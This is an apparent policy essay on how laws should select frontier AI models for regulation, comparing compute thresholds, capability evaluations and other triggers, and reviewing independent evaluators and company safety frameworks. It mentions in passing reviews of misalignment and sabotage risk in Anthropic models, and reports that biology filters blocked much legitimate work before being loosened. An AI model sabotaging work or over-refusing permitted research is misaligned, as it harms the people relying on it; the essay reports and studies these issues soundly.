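Many outside reviews have had far less access than this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers, was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can find holes in its argument, but they can't discover that someone ran the underlying test badly.

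Giving outsiders deeper access can turn up things the developer has missed, even before their review begins. Anthropic found the transcripts that led to the fourth incident while it was assembling material to share with METR, which hadn't yet looked at anything.

### Compared with checking a compute figure

Checking training compute is closer to auditing an electricity bill. If a developer rents its chips, the provider's records show how many it used and for how long. Suppose they show 20,000 chips for 90 days, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The most those chips could have done is:

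20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. But at a more realistic 40% of rated speed, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it. The records therefore establish a ceiling, and the auditor needs the developer's training logs to learn how efficiently the chips ran and whether they all worked on one model. The auditor also needs a rule about which operations count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* noted that there was no agreed standard for this, although a statute can supply its own. (Ways of evading a compute threshold come up under "What should the first trigger be, and where do tests fit after it?".)

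| | Checking a capability score | Checking training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Needed, usually without safeguards | Not needed |
| Company records | Training data, test logs, all set-ups tried | Chip use and training logs |
| Evidence held by others | Results from anyone who can test the model | A cloud provider's records, if the chips are rented |
| Skills | Elicitation and knowledge of the danger | Accounting and knowledge of hardware |
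| Doubt that remains | Whether the model could do better | How efficiently the chips ran |

Bommasani and colleagues are still right that an evaluation can be easier to verify than compute, at least for a harmless benchmark and a released model. Anyone with an account and some money can rerun an arithmetic test, but there is no way to look up how many chips a company used. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

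The advantage mostly disappears for the tests that a law on dangerous AI would use, because the public version of a model may refuse to do them and the questions may be secret. Models with published weights are an exception, because outsiders can remove the safeguards. For a model that its developer keeps in-house, a regulator needs legal powers to check either a test score or a compute figure. With those powers, it can verify the compute figure much more conclusively, because no amount of access will prove that a low score was the best the model could do.

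### When companies decide whether they are covered

New York City already lets employers judge for themselves whether a city law covers their automated hiring tools. The law requires employers to have covered tools audited for bias and to publish the results. In a 2024 study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, Wright and colleagues found few published audits and described the outcome as "null compliance".

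The word "null" is apt because someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply. To find out, an enforcement agency would have to investigate how each employer without a posted audit makes its hiring decisions.

A capability trigger would have the same problem. If a developer published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether its model had scored below the threshold or the developer had tested it badly or not at all. Developers also classify themselves under California's compute threshold, so the state can't rely on their honesty there either. But computing that costs tens of millions of dollars involves invoices and suppliers that the state could check, and a skipped test leaves no such evidence.

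Employees could report manipulated tests if the law protects them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not be illegal. An engineer who reported that colleagues had stopped trying to raise a model's score might therefore have no protection. A statute with a capability trigger would need to make careless elicitation a violation, or protect good-faith reports of risk more broadly.

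Requiring more reports isn't enough on its own. Even where the law requires reports of bad reactions to vaccines, there is some evidence of low compliance, according to the same authors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to combine trust with verification, in which companies design and disclose their safety practices and public bodies have the power to check them. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

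### Who the evaluators are

Evaluators work for governments, non-profits and, increasingly, consultancies. AISI is the best-known government body. It was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR focuses on autonomous abilities and research automation, and SecureBio on biology. The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September through Faculty, its specialist AI business. AI evaluation isn't a licensed profession, so there is no register that shows how many people can do it.

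A rough calculation suggests a shortage of evaluation capacity. If the Massachusetts schedule applied to ten developers, each would need at least three evaluations a year, or at least 30 in all. AISI has evaluated an average of about 15 systems a year, and not every study covered every catastrophic risk. Staffing is the tightest limit. METR sent six people when it began embedding staff at Anthropic in October, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

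Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. That would pay for more than 60 demanding examinations a year at $6.3 million each, the top of the range estimated earlier, although much of the money will presumably go on hiring, training and tools.

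Evaluators mostly work for the companies whose systems they audit, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so an evaluator that embarrasses a client may lose the next contract. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Yet it pays its evaluator, Accenture, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to want reassuring results.

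Personal ties can compromise an evaluator's independence as much as fees can. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

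METR's record is some evidence against capture. The organisation publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. The new arrangement gives METR's embedded staff access similar to an employee's and, according to Boero, lets them publish without a company veto. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, perhaps just when the findings become damaging, and embedded evaluators still have no common standards for what they may see or how they should report it. A statute could set rules for access and reporting. It could also require every covered developer to pay fees and have a public body choose the evaluators, so that no company hired its own.

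### The dispute over mandatory evaluation

Anthropic, which supports mandatory independent evaluation, disagrees with OpenAI and Google over the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard, and calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". In arguing for outside evaluators generally, Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a mandate, because it has already committed to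 embedded evaluators and its rivals would have to take on the same burden.

The objections on record to the proposal come from OpenAI. The company told Ryan that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators fear. It also wants states to follow one standard, in line with the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

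The proposal doesn't let the state or an evaluator hold up a release, which weakens the warning about delay. Evaluations would still take up security staff's time, and a cautious company might choose to wait for a result. The argument for uniform rules is stronger, because a developer that had to satisfy several states with different schedules would pay for duplicate work, which would also take up the time of the few qualified evaluators.

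The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires, so the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. A developer with a vague framework and weak tests could pass every year. An evaluator who examines the model directly can find a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed, but there may not be enough evaluators to do this at least three times a year.

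Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, OpenAI can decide who examines its models, how often, and how much they see.

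## What have developers done when their own tests were inconclusive?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter safeguards to models because their tests couldn't establish whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic has since found its thresholds so ambiguous that it no longer relies on fixed tests. The companies could decide what an unclear result meant because they had written the rules themselves, but legislators writing a statute would have to decide that in advance.

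### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The company names a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to specific safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Several states and the EU now expect large developers to have one.

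These frameworks are the longest trial so far of capability thresholds with real consequences. Conditions were favourable because the companies had full access to their own models, could hire experts, and didn't have to work out who was covered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that most companies chose capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Capability thresholds turned out to be harder to measure than the companies had hoped.

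### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Scores had risen enough that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such a weapon, but it hadn't shown that the model would help them.

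Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below it, so an inconclusive result was enough to require them. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that screen prompts and answers for weapons work, rewards for people who found jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of model weights because the files are very large. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

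Anthropic could take precautions fairly easily because it had already started the work. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards while its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them. A developer that first saw the ambiguous scores a week before launch would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the safeguards.

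In June 2026 Anthropic was still only "treating" Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have this ability. This judgment came 16 months after the Opus 4 decision and concerned a much stronger model, so it doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

The filters interfered with legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the removed blocks had fallen on harmless questions, the filters had been a substantial hindrance to biologists.

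### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer terminal for its user. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but rated it High as a precaution and activated the associated safeguards.

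The agent's scores on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities were similar to those of o3, an earlier model that the company had not put in this class. A rule based only on scores would probably have put both in the same class. OpenAI made the same precautionary decision, in almost the same words, for GPT-5's reasoning model the following month.

The High classification did not convey OpenAI's doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product to receive it, and said this meant the model can give novices meaningful assistance. OpenAI defines the threshold that way, but did not say it had found that the model could do this. The same thing could happen with a legal classification. Once a statute lists a model as dangerous, customers and courts may treat the listing as a finding of fact.

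### Claude Mythos 5.2

By 2026 the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models had crossed its higher biological threshold, CB-2. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without the rare specialist the team would otherwise have had to recruit. Such a team could, for example, have millions of dollars and include recent PhDs from leading universities. There might be only a few hundred of these specialists in the world.

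In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the company's report on the model. Teams used the model on two research exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Some results were worrying:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the equivalent exercise with Claude Opus 5.5.
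- In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other, 14 of 16 said so.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so on the graders' estimate the model made the work about seven times as fast. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. A specialist would catch these mistakes, but the threshold is about teams without one.

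This supports Anthropic's decision reasonably well, though the time savings are opinions rather than measurements. It is less clear what result would have led to the opposite decision. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold, but complains that nobody knows how high the numbers would have had to be to cross it. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, and that this usually produces good decisions.

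He also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump. He argues that each model does a little better than the last until somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that have held them all back. This is a strong objection, because those weaknesses are partly failures of judgement, and a better set-up or a more knowledgeable user might make up for them without any change to the model. The steady rise in scores is some evidence that the next model will also be a modest improvement, but it can't show how far the present one is from becoming much more useful.

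### When the threshold moves

The decision about Mythos 5.2 also depended on a definition that Anthropic had recently changed. A March 2025 version of the policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and not other ways it might help.

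In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to the 2025 threshold but doesn't meet the 2026 one, which requires a model to replace experts, not just help them work faster.

The newer definition is defensible, since almost any useful scientific tool helps a well-funded laboratory. Anthropic also kept its protections in place, releasing Claude Fable 5.1, the widely available version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Still, the company treated Opus 4 as above the threshold because of uncertainty, but treated Mythos 5 as below the threshold despite uncertainty. The evidence may justify this difference, because a developer that can't rule something out may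 think it fairly likely or fairly unlikely. But outsiders can't tell from the published wording how much doubt Anthropic will tolerate.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been even less stable. As early as February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold then in force, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had reached the threshold.

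In April and July Anthropic clarified a newer version of the threshold. A model can meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that the speed of progress at the company had roughly doubled, which is almost exactly at the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. Anthropic decided that it hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The estimate alone can't settle the dispute, partly because METR compared the current pace with a different period from the one used in Anthropic's policy.

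### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's original policy paired each level of capability with a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Keeping that commitment requires knowing when a model has reached that level.

Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in two steps. In October 2024, because its best tests kept changing, it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) called its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and said that the science of evaluation couldn't give decisive answers.

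Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished.

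Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade competitors and governments to act as well. It could add safeguards to its own models when test results were inconclusive, but such results were weak grounds for asking anyone else to do so. A regulator that had to defend its decision in court would have the same problem.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that a frontier developer make a "strong argument" about the risk that remains, but doesn't specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For known biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument can rest on safeguards as well as on the model's limits. Making such an argument is more demanding than passing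 a test, but the argument is also harder to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

Anthropic now separates these recommendations for the industry from its own plans, and says it can't commit to following all of the recommendations alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead over competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors have good safeguards. Anthropic blamed this retreat partly on ambiguous tests, but also on a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of the highest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

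### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two main levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development.

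Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and adds early-warning tests with an *alert threshold*, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. A positive result therefore leads to closer study and preparation without having to prove that the model is dangerous. This suits uncertain evidence better than a single threshold, though it has the weaknesses of any safety margin.

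The frameworks differ more in what happens after a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, some list the safeguards a company must then apply, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A list is easier for an outsider to check, but the second assessment comes closer to measuring danger, although it depends on risk estimates that experts find hard to make. Anthropic has moved from the first approach towards the second.

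### Deciding when to test

Even companies with strong reasons to test can't run a full evaluation on every version of a model, so they use simpler rules to decide when one is due. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required a test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines training compute with gains from better algorithms, and at least every three months. Anthropic also aimed to ensure that a model that just passed would need six times the effective compute to become dangerous, which left some margin before the next test.

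The time this gives depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy illustrates ordinary progress with threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain from better algorithms, which together make ninefold growth in effective compute. If that takes a year, the fourfold increase that triggers the next test takes about seven and a half months, and the sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, the next test is due in under four months, and the buffer lasts about five.

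Within a year, Anthropic had trouble following these rules. It reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company said that nobody yet knew how to predict one with confidence. It judged that none of this had made its models materially less safe. It then dropped the buffer. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led staff to run tests often instead of improving them.

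Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules are more flexible than a threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute, but they rely partly on judgement, and an outsider can't tell when one applies.

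Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's first version used a twofold increase. All three companies used compute as the measure, but the difference in thresholds shows how little evidence there was for any particular number.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how a company can also reserve its most expensive tests for the models that need them. The company first compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, using ordinary benchmarks or sometimes only part of each. If the new model does better, testers look for *bottleneck* skills, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, without which an attack would probably fail. If the model has those too, they simulate a large part of the attack with human participants. Benchmarks can miss a new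 ability, such as operating a computer, so experts have to consider separately whether such an ability changes the danger.

This sequence saves a lot of money on models well behind the frontier. It saves less each year on the best models, because they pass the quick tests and go on to the slow ones, which have produced the ambiguous results.

### Who has to prove what?

The decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are good evidence that precaution can work. Both companies released their products, and Anthropic described the cost of its safeguards as reasonable. The decisions are weaker evidence for writing a capability trigger into law, because the companies were choosing safeguards for their own products and could change their minds.

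A developer can act on a small chance of danger. If safeguards cost *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* from a model that has the ability, they are worthwhile when the chance *p* that the model has it satisfies:

p > C / H

If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm if the model is dangerous, they are worth their cost once the chance of danger exceeds 2%. A company doesn't have to announce its threshold or apply it consistently, but a legislature has to decide whether the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it isn't, and how strong the proof must be. If the regulator had to show that danger was more likely than not, it probably couldn't have required the safeguards on Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because neither developer claimed to have shown that.

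Suppose 1,000 models take a test and ten of them have a dangerous ability. Two of the ten clearly pass, one clearly fails, and the other seven get inconclusive results, as do 100 of the harmless models.

| Who has to prove the case | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, that the model is dangerous | 2 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| The developer, that the model is safe | 9 of 10 | 100 of 990 |

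The law misses most of the dangerous models if the regulator bears the burden of proof, but if developers bear it, the law covers more than ten harmless models for every dangerous one. Many of those harmless models will belong to small companies that can't afford a laboratory trial to show that their models are harmless. Better tests would shrink the inconclusive group, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the group can also grow as models improve, because they pass the easy tests before anyone has finished the hard ones.

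This burden, like a wide safety margin, is much easier to justify when the law has already selected a few dozen developers by other means. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the developer, and the company followed that policy. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so such a rule would have some legal force there, although the developer could still rewrite it.

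Companies' caution in 2025 doesn't show that a legal duty is unnecessary, because the safeguards were nearly ready and didn't stop the release. Anthropic says that one company may be unable to reach the next levels of safeguards alone, and that a company that paused for safety could fall behind less careful rivals. A developer in that position has a strong motive to read an ambiguous result as a pass. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are good enough, while trying to spare smaller developers the burden. The third parties would still need a way to choose the developers before seeing their arguments.

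## What should the first trigger be, and where do tests fit after it?

Training compute is still the best first trigger for a law on frontier models, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Compute has become a poorer guide to capability since 2024, so a law that relies on it also needs a way to cover dangerous models below the threshold. Capability evaluations should come second, to help determine which safeguards a covered developer must keep.

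### Five possible triggers

The table applies the six tests of a good trigger to five candidates.

| Test | Training compute | Capability scores | Risk estimates | Developer's spending or revenue | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Weakly: leaves out algorithms and use | Fairly well for the skill tested | Best in principle, but very imprecise | Weakly: shows resources, not abilities | Well for accidents, badly for misuse |
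| Easy to measure | Yes, once the law says what counts | No: scores depend on the set-up | No | Revenue yes; AI spending needs accounting rules | Yes for hosted services, no for downloaded models |
| Available early | Yes, before training | No, only after training | Only as a guess | Yes, from last year's accounts | No, only after release |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes, with bills and training logs | Only with deep access | They can check the reasoning | Yes, through audited accounts | Partly, from company records |
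| Hard to evade | Fairly, except through distillation and reuse | No | No | Fairly, if affiliates count | Fairly: few companies want fewer customers |
| Spares small developers | Yes, but less every year | No: everyone has to test | No: everyone has to assess | Yes | Mostly, but a small team's model can be popular |

Legislators care most about how well a first filter tracks risk, and compute does this badly. Capability scores and risk estimates track risk better, but they do badly on almost everything else a first filter needs.

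Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's aim. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small companies, one worried about misuse could use test results, and one worried about disruption to society could count users. Given practical limits, they conclude that compute may work best as an easy first filter but should not be the only measure. That seems right, although it leaves open which other measures should accompany compute.

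### Spending, revenue and users

General measures of company size are poor triggers for AI regulation, because a small laboratory can build an influential model, while a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees might only be trying out a chatbot.

A bill introduced in California in December 2026, SB 27, uses a more specific measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would limit the share of computing that such a company may devote to this research. It would also make the company wait for a set period after a model's weights last changed before using the model to automate research. (Lifland and colleagues support the bill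 and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.)

Spending suits these duties because they concern how a company does research rather than what one model can do. A spending trigger also avoids arguments about which experiments belong to which model. But a company that spent $5 million copying the abilities of someone else's model would stay below the $1 billion threshold, so spending would be a poor choice as the only trigger for rules about dangerous models. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as frontier research.

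The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI would pick out models whose failure would affect many people, but it would do little about biological weapons, because an attack needs only one user. The developer of a downloadable model also may not know how many people use it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. That combination could work as an additional trigger after release.

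### Frontier models below the thresholds

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how much a compute threshold can miss. Bommasani and colleagues listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. The developers of three of them published enough for outsiders to estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those.

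| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All three fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below the 10²⁶ in American state laws. The estimates leave out post-training, but for QwQ-32B to reach even the EU's threshold, Alibaba would have had to use nearly twice as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. The same method gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in July 2025.

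These models were not necessarily dangerous, and a law aimed at the largest training runs was never meant to catch them. Transformer argues that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If better algorithms halve the compute an ability needs every nine months, an ability that first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP will need 10²⁶ after two and a half years and 10²⁵ after five. Regulators could use that time to learn what to look for.

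Distillation can considerably shorten the delay between a dangerous ability first appearing and its spread to smaller models. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to catch the ability when it first appears, but it is poorly suited to tracking that spread.

### Post-training since 2024

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because they assumed that post-training uses little. Post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%.

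Reasoning models have made that assumption unsafe. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, or 5% of the roughly 2.8 million used for V3 itself, which is within Heim and Koessler's range. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. Because Anthropic and other developers treat compute as commercially sensitive, outsiders can't easily work out the split for current models.

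Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so California's law covers the model. Under the method Heim and Koessler recommended, the count would be 6 × 10²⁵ and the model would be exempt. California and the EU were right to count both kinds of training.

Heim and Koessler had two other reasons for leaving post-training out of the compute total. Scaling laws described only pre-training, and recalculating the total for every fine-tuned version of a model would burden developers heavily. That burden is real for the thousands of people who adapt open models, but a law can exempt small modifications. For instance, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than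 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Regulators could also set a separate threshold for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international limits on AI, one of which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A separate limit would cover a developer that used an enormous amount of post-training compute on somebody else's small model. The exact numbers are hard to justify. Among the four proposals that give figures, the threshold for banning training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

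### Better algorithms and effective compute

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Effective compute adjusts for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, algorithms became about 32 times as efficient between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would match one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the methods of early 2023, or about 16 times GPT-4's compute.

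An effective compute threshold would stay closer to a fixed level of capability, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it. The figure depends on how performance is measured. The same model might count as ten times GPT-4's compute when measured by prediction error and 50 times when measured by coding, so developers and regulators would argue over which measure to use. Nobody can calculate effective compute reliably before training, and publishing it could reveal how good a company's algorithms are. If the law used a benchmark to measure performance, effective compute would have all the problems of a capability trigger. It is more useful inside companies, which have used it to decide when to test again.

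### Ways around a compute threshold

*Beyond Training*, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and running the model with unusually large amounts of compute.

Adding up the compute from every stage of training closes much of the gap when one company does all the work, but less of it when a company starts from somebody else's model. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run towards a modified model's total. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold themselves. A start-up that used 10²³ operations to train an open model to hack would therefore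 seem to be outside the law, even if the original developer had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the model was over the threshold.

Legislators could attribute the original developer's compute to anyone who modifies or distils a large model. This rule would also cover students and hobbyists who train small models on a chatbot's answers, so the rule would need an exemption for harmless changes, and somebody would have to test whether a change was harmless.

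Compute at the time of use is harder to fit into a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a training-compute threshold could become as powerful as one above it if it gets enough compute when it runs. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute, but newer models can use far more than older ones.

Adding this compute to the training total wouldn't work. A model with R1's 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce a token, at two operations per parameter. A billion-token task would take 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one 45,000th of the model's training compute, so counting one user's task would barely change the total even if the extra computing made the model much more capable. If the total included everybody's use, and users generated ten trillion tokens a day, their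 compute would exceed the training compute in less than five days. Whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend mostly on how popular it was.

The same essay suggests keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one. A lower training threshold allows for extra computing that users may add later, but it covers more harmless models. In the second stage, testers can measure the effect of extra computing directly by giving the model a large computing budget.

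### Small specialised models

Some dangerous models aren't general-purpose. Biological design tools, which can predict the structure of proteins, for example, typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By July 2024, only one model was thought to have reached it.

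Heim and Koessler weren't sure that a threshold of 10²³ operations made sense for these tools. Data quality matters more for them than for chatbots, and many laboratories can afford that much computation. A better first filter might depend on the kind of data, such as sequences from dangerous viruses. Developers know what data they plan to use, so this filter could still apply before training.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

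The best-known case against compute thresholds comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI developer Cohere. In a July 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In a summary, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all raise capability without much more compute, and that risk also depends on how people use a model. It adds that a threshold might encourage developers to stay just below it instead of making their models safer.

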